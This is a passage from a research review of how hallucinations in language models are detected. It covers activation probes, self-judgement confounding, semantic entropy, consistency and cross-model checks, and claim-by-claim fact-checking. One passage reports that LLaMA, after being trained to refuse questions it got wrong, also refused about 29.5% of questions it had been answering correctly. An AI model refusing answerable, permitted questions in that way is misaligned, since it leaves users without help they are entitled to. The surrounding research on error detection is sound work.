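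That range is a share of only the errors a model makes on questions it can reliably answer, which are a small group. Mistral-7B reliably gave the right answer to about 311 of 1,000 Natural Questions, but with ordinary-looking prompts it got about 28 of those wrong. By the measure that gives one of the highest figures, 42%, it made about 12 of those 28 errors with high certainty. It gave no right answer in six attempts at another 642 questions. High-certainty errors on questions a model can reliably answer are therefore a small part of all the errors these models make, though they could be a larger part for a model that can answer more questions.

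Methods for detecting uncertainty look for a low probability or for disagreement between repeated answers, and high-certainty errors show little of either. This is partly true by definition, since the researchers selected these errors for their certainty. Random variation alone should produce a different set of them under each prompt, but on Natural Questions the sets from two different prompts overlapped by 13–41%, compared with 4–14% for random samples of errors of the same size. Some questions therefore seem more likely to produce high-certainty errors, although most of these errors still depend on the prompt.

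The problem was worse in models further trained as assistants. About a fifth of the original Mistral model's errors on known questions had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while in the assistant version about a fifth had one of at least 0.9. A cut-off that works before this training may therefore let many more errors through afterwards.

A standard probe lost only a little accuracy on errors the model made with certainty, while methods based on uncertainty lost much more. This suggests that the activations contain useful information that the probabilities do not.

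### What probes add

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) studied whether models can assess their own answers. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) instead trained a probe on true and false statements, and it learned to tell them apart. The second title claims more than the method can show, because a probe can separate true statements from false ones using anything that tends to differ between them.

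Recent detectors read other parts of the network or read the same parts in a new way. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, used attention, the weights by which each head distributes its focus over the earlier tokens. For T earlier tokens, the measure is

divergence = ln T − entropy of the weights

The measure is zero if an attention head spreads its weight evenly, and with 100 tokens it reaches 4.6 if all the weight is on one of them. A simple classifier then learned from marked answers which heads to use. On three models with three to seven billion parameters, it reached an AUROC of 0.89–0.91 on TruthfulQA (a test of popular misconceptions), 0.84–0.85 on trivia, 0.78–0.80 on questions that combine several facts, and 0.77–0.95 on school mathematics.

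The TruthfulQA result is striking because Ganesh and colleagues found that none of their four uncertainty scores separated right from wrong answers on that test. Unlike those scores, van Dijk's classifier learned from marked answers to the same test, though the samples from it were small. Marked answers matter because, as van Dijk notes, a head may concentrate its attention on a misleading word as well as on a useful one. The classifier has to learn which patterns accompany errors, and a pattern learned on one test may not hold on another.

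*Prompt embeddings* are trainable numbers that researchers add to a model's input. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) combines them with a probe and improves on standard probes across several datasets and model sizes. However, the comparison uses the same kind of questions as the training did, and users may ask other kinds.

A high AUROC also doesn't show whether reading the activations is worth the effort. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first combined everything they could collect without the activations: the prompt, the answer's text and form, the token scores, the agreement between repeated answers and, in one task, the model's stated confidence. They then added the activations and measured the improvement for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

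In one task, the models wrote identifiers from two catalogues of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. Adding the activations raised the AUROC by only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, it raised the AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, but Llama's gain shrank to 0.039 when the comparison included the full text of the model's response.

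The first task leaves little room for improvement, because a classifier that saw only Qwen's identifiers already reached 0.98. Many identifiers appeared in both the training and the test data, so the classifier could probably learn which ones were real. The multiple-choice result better shows what activations add, and the gain there is modest. A developer who already records token probabilities and repeated answers may therefore gain little from adding a probe.

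### When truth and the model's judgement conflict

Even a probe trained on answers marked right or wrong may learn to recognise something other than correctness. A model usually judges its right answers to be right, so a probe could score well by detecting the model's own judgement. When Gemma checked its own trivia answers, for example, its verdict was correct about 82% of the time. On most test questions, a probe that detects correctness would therefore give the same result as one that only predicts the model's verdict.

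Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separates the two by looking at answers on which they disagree. Lu had four open models of up to 14 billion parameters answer each question eight times, and kept questions that received both right and wrong answers. The same model then judged one answer of each kind, and Lu kept only pairs on which it was fairly sure of both judgements. This gives four groups:

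| | Model judges the answer correct | Model judges the answer incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Endorsed right answer | Rejected right answer |
| Answer is wrong | Endorsed wrong answer | Rejected wrong answer |

A model that answers that 14 × 14 is 197 and then confirms it has endorsed a wrong answer. Comparing endorsed wrong answers with right answers the model rejects can show whether a score follows truth or the model's judgement. A score that follows truth should rank the rejected right answers higher, and one that follows the model's judgement should do the opposite.

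Lu recorded the activations at the last token of each answer, before the model was asked to judge it. From the averages of the four groups, Lu computed two *directions*, each a set of fixed weights for adding up an answer's activations into a score. The judgement direction is the average difference between endorsed and rejected answers, and the correctness direction is the average difference between right and wrong ones. Each is averaged so that the other distinction cancels out. The sum of the two directions equals the difference between endorsed right answers and rejected wrong ones, so a probe trained on answers where the model's judgement was right learns a mixture of both.

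The questions came from two subjects, mathematics problems and the names of film actors. Lu computed the directions on one subject and tested them on the other. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the judgement direction predicted the model's judgement, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.93. The correctness direction failed to predict truth in all eight, with an AUROC between 0.17 and 0.44. Values below 0.5 mean that it tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected. So the direction meant to capture correctness also followed the model's judgement when tested on another subject.

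A direction computed the usual way, from the difference between right and wrong answers without using the model's judgements, also favoured the endorsed wrong answers, and did so in all eight tests. Differences in token probability and answer length did not explain the results. Lu found the same pattern when applying the directions to TruthfulQA and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

Even when Lu tested new questions from the same subject, the correctness direction worked for only one model on one subject, Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics. That single success still suggests that some information about correctness can exist apart from the model's judgement.

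Lu deliberately chose difficult cases, using only questions on which a model gave both right and wrong answers and judged them with some confidence. The sample therefore doesn't show how often truth and judgement conflict in ordinary use. The directions are also simple averages, and a more complex probe trained for one task might do better. Within those limits, the result undermines a common argument for probes, that a signal which works across subjects must represent truth. Kumaran and colleagues' probe provides similar evidence, as it predicted Gemma's verdict far better than its correctness.

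### Familiar subjects and missing facts

The model's judgement may in turn depend on whether it recalled the answer from something it had learned about the subject. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly reflect such recall. In their example, a model that has read a great deal about Barack Obama may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", because the two names often appear together. The same association gives the right answer if the sentence is about where he studied. For an obscure person, the model has no such association and produces any plausible city.

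Cheang and colleagues gave two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, 12,293 unfinished factual sentences. They tested whether an answer relied on the sentence's subject by blocking attention from the subject's name and measuring how much the next-token probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer *associated* if it depended on the name more strongly than the average right answer did, and *unassociated* otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

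They then tested how well several signals separated each kind of error from right answers. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

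For associated errors, token probability was no better than guessing. The best probe did better, but it would still rank about three in ten pairs in the wrong order. A test that mixes the two kinds of error in the proportions above would consist mostly of the kind that is easier to detect, so its overall score could look reassuring.

This is somewhat circular, because the researchers defined associated errors by a property they share with right answers. To address this, they also altered the activations at the subject's name and at the last token, and these changes too affected associated errors and right answers in similar ways. Still, the AUROC of 0.69 means that the activations differ somewhat between the two. The probes in *HACK* likewise found differences between right and wrong answers when the models had the knowledge to answer correctly in both cases. It is therefore fair to say that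 the activations reflect mainly, but not only, recall.

Associated errors are most common on popular subjects, which people are likely to ask about. The researchers divided the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia views. For the most popular group, 52% of LLaMA's answers were right, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. For the least popular, the figures were 5%, 1% and 94%. Associated errors made up about 29% of all errors in the most popular group and about 1% in the least popular.

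Training a model to refuse questions ran into the same difficulty. After Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It also refused 28% of the questions that led to associated errors, but it refused about as many (29.5%) of the questions it had been answering correctly. When they trained it on questions that had led to associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

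A 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, published on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, suggests how familiarity can turn off a warning. The researchers traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, answers a question. They broke its activations down into *features*, patterns that respond to a recognisable concept, and followed which features strengthened or weakened others.

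By default, a user's question activates "can't answer" features, which make the model more likely to apologize instead of answering. A name also activates features for unfamiliar names, which strengthen this effect. If the name is familiar, other features suppress both sets and the model answers. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin because nothing suppressed the default.

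The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they strengthened the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport. When they weakened those features during the question about Jordan, its replies sometimes suggested uncertainty.

The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact needed to answer the question. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it couldn't name one. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

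This may explain invented references, which the theory about facts that appear only once does not explain well. An author or a topic may be familiar enough to turn off the default, while the specific title is missing or hard to retrieve. The evidence for this explanation comes from a single case. The researchers also had to change the features much more than they vary naturally, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

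Independent evidence supports the familiarity signal. Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions in a model's activations that show whether it recognises a person or a film, and used them to make the model refuse questions about subjects it knew. A later forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, examined the same small Google model in several languages. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering worked on this false belief just as it did on true ones, so the signal showed that the model had an answer, whether or not the answer was right.

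### What carries over to leading models

These studies most consistently find a signal of whether the model recognises the subject and favours its own answer. This signal predicts errors because models make more of them on unfamiliar subjects. None of the studies finds a signal that reliably tracks truth when a familiar association or the model's own judgement favours a false answer. Such a signal would be hard for a network to develop in general, because if it has learned a false statement as firmly as a true one, it has nothing to check the answer against. When the network contains the right fact but produces a wrong one, a probe has more information for detecting the error, and the results in *HACK* suggest that it can use some of that information.

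Nearly all the evidence comes from open models with at most 27 billion parameters, and the results don't change consistently with model size. In Asaria and colleagues' tests, token probabilities became more informative with size in the Llama models, with AUROC rising from 0.78 to 0.86, but the largest Qwen model had the lowest AUROC in its family, 0.73. Simhi and colleagues found that Gemma-2-27B's certainty in its errors on known questions was about the same as the nine-billion-parameter version's, or slightly higher.

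The basic mechanism probably carries over to other models. It appears in both a small open model and a commercial one, and GPT-5-mini did better than chance at abstaining from SimpleQA questions it would get wrong. The detection rates are much less likely to carry over. A model that has learned more obscure facts should make fewer unassociated errors, which are the easiest to detect. If associated errors do not fall as fast, they will make up a growing share of the remaining errors, and the same detector will miss a larger share of the total.

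Only the companies that run closed models can test this on them, because outside researchers have no access to the activations. A single AUROC for all errors would not be enough, since good results on easy cases can hide a failure on hard ones. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of error separately, and for a leading model the figure for associated errors would be more useful.

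## Checking a model's answers against one another

Users of a commercial chatbot cannot read its activations, but they can ask it the same question again and compare the answers. If the model gives contradictory answers to equivalent prompts, at least one is wrong, and the user can know this without looking up the correct answer.

Equivalent prompts by definition share one correct answer, so if a model dates a treaty to 1648 and then, when asked in other words, to 1659, at least one date is wrong. The contradiction doesn't show which. Different answers don't prove an error if the prompts differ in meaning or if the answers are compatible, like the two birthplaces that Qwen3-235B gave for Richard Feynman.

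If both answers are 1659, either both are right or both are wrong, and a reader can't tell which from the answers alone. Agreement can still be evidence that an answer is right if the model repeats its right answers more often than its wrong ones. The strength of that evidence depends on the model and the questions, and measuring it requires an answer key.

### Comparing repeated answers

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used repeated answers to check long texts. The model first writes a passage at temperature zero, then writes 20 more from the same prompt at a higher temperature. For each sentence of the original, another prompt asks a language model whether one of the new passages supports it. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average over all 20 passages:

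score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀) / 20

If 15 of the 20 passages fail to support a sentence about someone's birthplace, the sentence scores 0.75. The method assumes that a fact the model has learned will recur across passages, while an invented detail will vary.

In the original test, GPT-3 wrote 238 encyclopedia articles, mostly about people, and annotators marked 73% of the 1,908 sentences as at least partly false. The method scored 93 out of 100 at detecting these sentences, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. The best score based on GPT-3's token probabilities was 88, and guessing would have scored 73. GPT-3 is long obsolete, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

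The method requires extra computation. Checking an article took 20 extra passages and, because the articles averaged eight sentences, about 160 comparisons. Using a small classifier for the comparisons instead of a language model lowered the score by only one point. Using four passages instead of 20 lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.78 to 0.76.

For shorter answers, Farquhar and colleagues measure how widely the meanings of repeated answers spread, which they call *semantic entropy*. They sample ten answers to a question and use a language model to sort them into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one meaning. The entropy is then

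semantic entropy = −Σ p(group) × ln p(group)

where p(group) is the total probability of the answers in a group. If the token probabilities are not available, the share of answers in the group serves instead. Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2:

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats

(A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural.) Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum entropy, ln 10, or about 2.30. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.45 in the example. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, whether they are right or wrong.

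In 2024 Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on models of the Llama 2 generation. It detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tests, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed over exact wordings. They warned that the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

The grouping step adds errors. Splitting answers that mean the same thing makes a model look unsure, and merging answers with different meanings hides a contradiction. When Llama 2 gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the program put these in separate groups and raised a false alarm. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that several automatic grouping methods agreed with a human on roughly 80–90% of pairs of answers.

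Semantic entropy takes less computation than SelfCheckGPT but still far more than generating a single answer. Besides the ten samples, it needs from 9 comparisons, if all the answers mean the same, to 45, if they all differ. Each comparison requires two checks, to see whether each answer implies the other.

### Questions whose answers constrain each other

Answers to different questions can also contradict each other. Software testers check for such inconsistencies with *metamorphic testing*, which they use when nobody knows a program's correct output in advance. They choose a relation that must hold between the outputs for related inputs, then check whether it does. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) applies the technique to language models. For example, if one answer is that A is older than B, another must not be that B is older than A.

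Other relations concern sets. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes tests for systems that translate questions into database queries. In some of these tests, the results of one query must be a subset of another's. For example, every customer on a list for Oslo should also be on the list for Norway. Because such tests don't need an answer key, researchers can run them in bulk. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports 561,267 test runs on three models.

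Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, give an example in which reversing a question exposes an error much more often than repeating it. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model correctly answered "No" in 198 of 200 runs. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly answered "No" in 126 of 200 runs. A user who received that wrong answer and repeated the question would have had a 37% chance of getting a different answer. Reversing the question would have produced a second "No", contradicting the first, 99% of the time.

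The error would have been harder to spot from the model's written reasoning. In the published example, the model compares hemispheres to answer one question, but answers the other on the grounds that "south of" has no practical meaning between continents. In other cases, models gave different release dates for the same film depending on the order of the question.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 leading models of the time on 4,834 such pairs, collecting ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as contradictory only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the failure matched a general lean towards "Yes" or "No" on questions of that type. By this strict standard, GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 13.5% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.14%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on 0.04% (two pairs).

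A model that rarely contradicts itself can still make many errors, because it can judge two opposite claims wrongly and remain consistent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) call this a *flip* in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. If a model accepts both the claim that 61 is below 72 and the claim that 61 is above 72, it has certainly made an error. If it accepts only the second, it has judged both claims wrongly, but it has still accepted one and rejected the other, as a model that got both right would.

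They tested 15 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that two models that both accepted a false claim also both accepted its opposite in 30–78% of cases, depending on the test. The joint contradiction proved a shared error only in those cases. Gorbett and colleagues also point out that a classifier trained to treat opposite claims consistently will rarely contradict itself, so nearly all its errors will be flips, in which it gets both claims wrong. Training a chatbot to be consistent could likewise remove the contradictions that warn of an error without correcting the error.

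How many errors a consistency check catches depends on which relation between answers it tests. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) gave models recordings and transcripts of children's speech and asked whether the speaker was over 13 and, separately, over 18. In 264 of 8,340 pairs of answers (3.2%), the answers implied that the speaker was over 18 but not over 13, which is impossible. All the children were under 13, so every "yes" was an error. For recordings, the share of wrong answers to the over-13 question ranged from 2.5% to 42.5%, depending on the model and the type of clip. The check therefore missed many errors, because a model that wrongly answers "yes" to both questions is still consistent.

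A cross-check that also asked for an estimate of the speaker's age worked better. Stewart and colleagues counted someone as 13 or older only if both the estimate and the yes-or-no answer indicated it. This brought the error rate for recordings below 3% in ten of twelve combinations of model and study, but required two calls to the model instead of one. The rule works because the two questions tend to produce errors on different attempts, but this variation also gives a child who keeps trying another chance to pass. In one condition, 23.6% of children passed at least once over repeated checks.

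### Errors that come out the same every time

None of these comparisons exposes an error that the model repeats consistently. Ganesh and colleagues found that uncertainty scores track consistency better than correctness, and Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this weakens several kinds of detector. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered each trivia or science question once at temperature zero and 15 times with some randomness. The researchers called an error *self-consistent* if all 16 answers had the same meaning. They tested how well each detector separated right answers from self-consistent errors and from other errors. The table gives the range of AUROC across the models and tests.

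| Detector | Errors that vary between runs | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy has to fail on self-consistent errors, because the researchers selected them for having no variation in meaning. Its score can even fall below 0.5, since some correct answers do vary in meaning and therefore look more suspicious than the errors. The other rows are more informative because they show that the detectors that weren't used in the selection all did worse on self-consistent errors too.

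Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Comparing repeated answers therefore works best on the errors that larger models make less often. Similarly, more effort removed most of GPT-6.2 Astra's mixed results on *Humanity's First Exam* but none of its repeated failures.

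On hard questions, how often a model repeats an answer may be almost no guide to whether the answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that members of a graduate computing course had collected from models in the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 answers per question in each run. On the graduate-level questions of GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. Its most common answer was right in 52% of those cases, compared with 48% of all cases, so a user who trusted only the high-agreement answers would have gained four percentage points in accuracy.

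Agreement between answers was a more useful signal for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it was told to reason step by step. The model was right in 58% of all cases and in 72% of those with high agreement. In a smaller check with ten answers per question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions and Claude Opus 4.7 on 36%. Some of these errors may be faults in the answer key, and agreement should be a better sign of correctness on easier material. Still, in each family, the more consistent model's agreement was not the more reliable sign of a correct answer.

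Changing the prompt can reveal errors that repeating it would miss. Ding shuffled the answer options of 48 GPQA questions and collected 50 answers for each order. GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same across the orders on only 56% of questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. The most common of 50 answers seldom changes by chance unless another answer is nearly as common, so much of the change probably came from the order of the options. Someone with a fixed number of attempts may therefore learn more by varying the prompt than by repeating it.

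It is safer to use agreement to decide when to stop sampling, because the user doesn't have to assume that the consensus is right. Ding simulated a rule that stops once the answers reach a consensus. It needed an average of 20 answers instead of 50, and the majority answer was just as accurate.

### Sorting errors by whether a rewording cures them

A self-consistent error may still depend on the prompt's wording, because repeating one prompt doesn't show how the model would answer a reworded one. In October 2026, Kim and colleagues sorted errors by rewording the prompts, then tested how well 14 published methods detect or correct each kind. The models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, answered short factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA without access to documents.

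The researchers put each question in up to 30 paraphrases, checked to contain no hints. They combined these with three instructions that ask for a short answer and five settings for how the program picks tokens. In a second version, they added an instruction that invites the model to say "I don't know" if it is uncertain. They then sorted the questions that the model had originally answered wrongly:

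- If any attempt produced the right answer, the error was wording-dependent (their "semantic illusion").
- If every attempt was wrong and none expressed doubt, the error was persistent and confident (their "confabulation").
- If every attempt was wrong but at least one expressed doubt, they called it "expressed uncertainty" and did not count it as a hallucination.

The tested methods received only the original question, not the paraphrases or the labels. The table shows the results for methods that use some measure of uncertainty. In each cell, the first figure is for labels made without the invitation to say "I don't know" and the second is for labels made with it.

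| Kind of error | Share of wrong answers | Missed by detectors | Corrected, of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording-dependent | 62% / 64% | 36% / 36% | 30% / 30% |
| Persistent and confident | 36% / 4% | 34% / 50% | 4% / 2% |
| Never right, some doubt expressed | 2% / 32% | 23% / 31% | 0% / 0.4% |

The drop from 36% to 4% shows that these models can express doubt about most of their persistent confident errors under some condition. But an error stops counting as persistent if the model expresses doubt on a single attempt, and with ten paraphrases and five settings, the invitation gives it up to 50 chances to do so. A user who adds the invitation to one prompt gives the model one chance, so the drop does not measure how often that user would see doubt.

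On average, the seven detectors missed half of the remaining persistent errors, those where the model expressed no doubt even when invited to. Miss rates varied widely between detectors, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. A miss rate also doesn't measure how many correct answers a detector flags by mistake.

The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the wording-dependent errors they flagged, but only 2–4% of the persistent ones. Only methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of persistent errors, about 20%. Methods that compare answers were best at correcting wording-dependent errors, probably because the right answer is sometimes among those they compare. The uncertainty signals that best detected persistent errors came from inside the network.

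The labels partly lead us to expect these differences in correction, since a model that sometimes gives the right answer is easier to correct than one that never does. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were not given the paraphrases, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't use paraphrasing. The labels are therefore useful for predicting which remedies will work, but the gap doesn't show that they separate knowledge from ignorance.

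Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed well with those based on all 30 (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so ten is a reasonable number for a study. But a user who tries one or two rewordings will often miss the right answer. For a typical wording-dependent error, the right answer appeared on 17% of the paraphrases with Gemma and 13% with Llama, so a majority vote would usually reject it.

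Those low percentages also raise the possibility that some right answers were lucky guesses, though Kim and colleagues treat one right answer as a sign that the model can access the knowledge. If a model has a 2% chance of guessing right on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has an 18% chance of at least one right answer in ten attempts and a 45% chance in 30. Real attempts are not fully independent, but the extra instructions and sampling settings add many more attempts. The researchers found that the paraphrases did not make the right answer noticeably more probable, which is evidence against hidden hints but not against luck.

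Most of the wording-dependent errors in Kim and colleagues' study would fail the stricter test in *HACK*, which required six right answers out of six. How often a model gives the right answer is more informative than either cut-off, especially when compared with how often it gives its most common wrong answer. If a model gives the right surname on five of 30 attempts and a different wrong one on each of the other 25, it is probably not just guessing. If the right answer appears as often as several wrong ones, it is weaker evidence that the model knows the answer.

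The labels also depend on which attempts were made, so the count of persistent errors is an upper limit. Attempts could also differ in their instructions or sampling settings, so simply rerunning the original prompt might have corrected some of the errors labelled "wording-dependent".

### Asking a different model

An error that one model repeats may not occur in another. Tan and colleagues looked at questions to which Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, and Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. On this evidence, checking against a second model would expose most of the errors that asking the first model again would miss.

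Other studies find much more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In one set of tests, two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions both got wrong, about twice as often as chance would predict. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of 12, too few to rule out chance.

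The form of the questions probably explains part of the difference. Tan and colleagues compared the meanings of freely written answers, where a model can be wrong in many ways. Multiple-choice questions leave only a few wrong options, and one of them may seem especially plausible. A second model should therefore help more with names and dates than with a choice among four options, though testing this directly would require asking the same questions in both forms. Tan and colleagues also counted only errors that Llama repeated consistently, so their 9.6% excludes questions on which it made the same error only some of the time.

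*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows why a majority vote can miss answers that some of the models get right. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so some model had given the right answer on about nine in ten of the questions the vote got wrong. Disagreement between the models could have been used to flag those questions for a person to check, but this would also have flagged many that the majority got right.

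Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, this overlap rises to 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the overlap to 8.2%, while cutting both error rates to 15% at the original correlation reduces it to 6.8%. Choosing more accurate models can therefore help more than choosing models whose errors are less correlated.

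Gorbett and colleagues trained probes to judge from open models' activations whether claims were true, then compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Overall, disagreement exposed about two in five of the more accurate probe's errors. Adding more models may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models used as judges provides only about two votes' worth of independent information.

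The second model's ability also explains much of the improvement in the last row of the table from Tan and colleagues. They trained a probe on a second model's activations while it processed the first model's answer, and combined its score with the original probe's. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a probe on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B raised this to 0.879, but that probe reached 0.874 alone. Adding a probe on a three-billion-parameter Llama model raised the original probe's AUROC only to 0.845. This smaller gain is better evidence that using a different model helps in itself, because the small model's probe alone was slightly worse than the original.

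A user with a weak or cheap model can therefore benefit a lot from having a stronger one check its answers. Someone who already uses one of the most capable models can't turn to a much stronger one, and can expect mainly the smaller benefit of a checker that makes different errors.

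## Checking answers against outside records

An outside record can expose an error that every model makes, which comparing the models' answers cannot do. This works only if the record was not itself produced by asking a model. For example, a university catalogue gives the true title of Kalai's dissertation even if every chatbot gives a made-up one.

Even so, in Kim and colleagues' tests, the methods that drew on outside knowledge corrected only about a fifth of the persistent errors they flagged. A record helps only if the checker finds the right one, reads it correctly and compares it with exactly what the answer claims.

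### Splitting an answer into claims

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw in 1867, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911 and was an inspiring teacher." An audit first splits the sentence into separate claims: Curie was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1867, and she won the physics prize in 1911. It leaves out the remark about her teaching because it is an opinion.

Most current systems use a language model to split an answer into claims. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) gives typical instructions. The model must write each claim so that it makes sense on its own, separate two halves of a sentence if they could get different verdicts, and preserve dates, quantities and negations. *TriQua* (2026) also excludes advice such as "You should verify this". It requires a "not" to stay attached to the relation it negates, because otherwise the audit could check the opposite of what the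 answer said.

The next step is to search for evidence on each claim and judge whether the evidence supports it. *EvoTrustRAG* uses the labels "supported", "contradicted" and "not enough information". A claim is "supported" only if the evidence matches its entity, relation, value and period. A search for Curie and 1911 turns up a Nobel Prize, but it was for chemistry (her physics prize came in 1903). A judge that matched only the name, the year and the words "Nobel Prize" would pass the false claim. The audit records each verdict with the passage and quotation behind it, so that a person can check it without repeating the search. Two of the three claims about Curie are supported, which gives the sentence a precision of 2/3.

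This method dates from 2023, when Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which splits biographies into "atomic facts" and measures what share of them a reliable source supports. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes later methods. SAFE (2024) extended the approach beyond biographies and added steps to resolve vague references and drop claims irrelevant to the question. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims.

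### How accurate the checkers are

*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods with newer ones on answers whose claims people had labelled. The table shows how many unsupported claims each checker wrongly passed. The search counts are averages over this test and a second one.

| Checker | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without search | 0 | 90% |
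| GPT-4.1, without search | 0 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, without search | 0 | 42% |
| SAFE | 107 | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19 | 50% |
| FActScore | 36 | 47% |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 36% |
| EAVer, built on Qwen3-8B | 3 | 36% |

Even the best checkers passed more than a third of the unsupported claims. SAFE searched the most and still passed two thirds, so more searching did not guarantee a better result. These figures may understate some checkers' errors, because a claim that a checker never extracts cannot count as wrongly passed. FActScore's extracted claims matched the human list poorly on this test.

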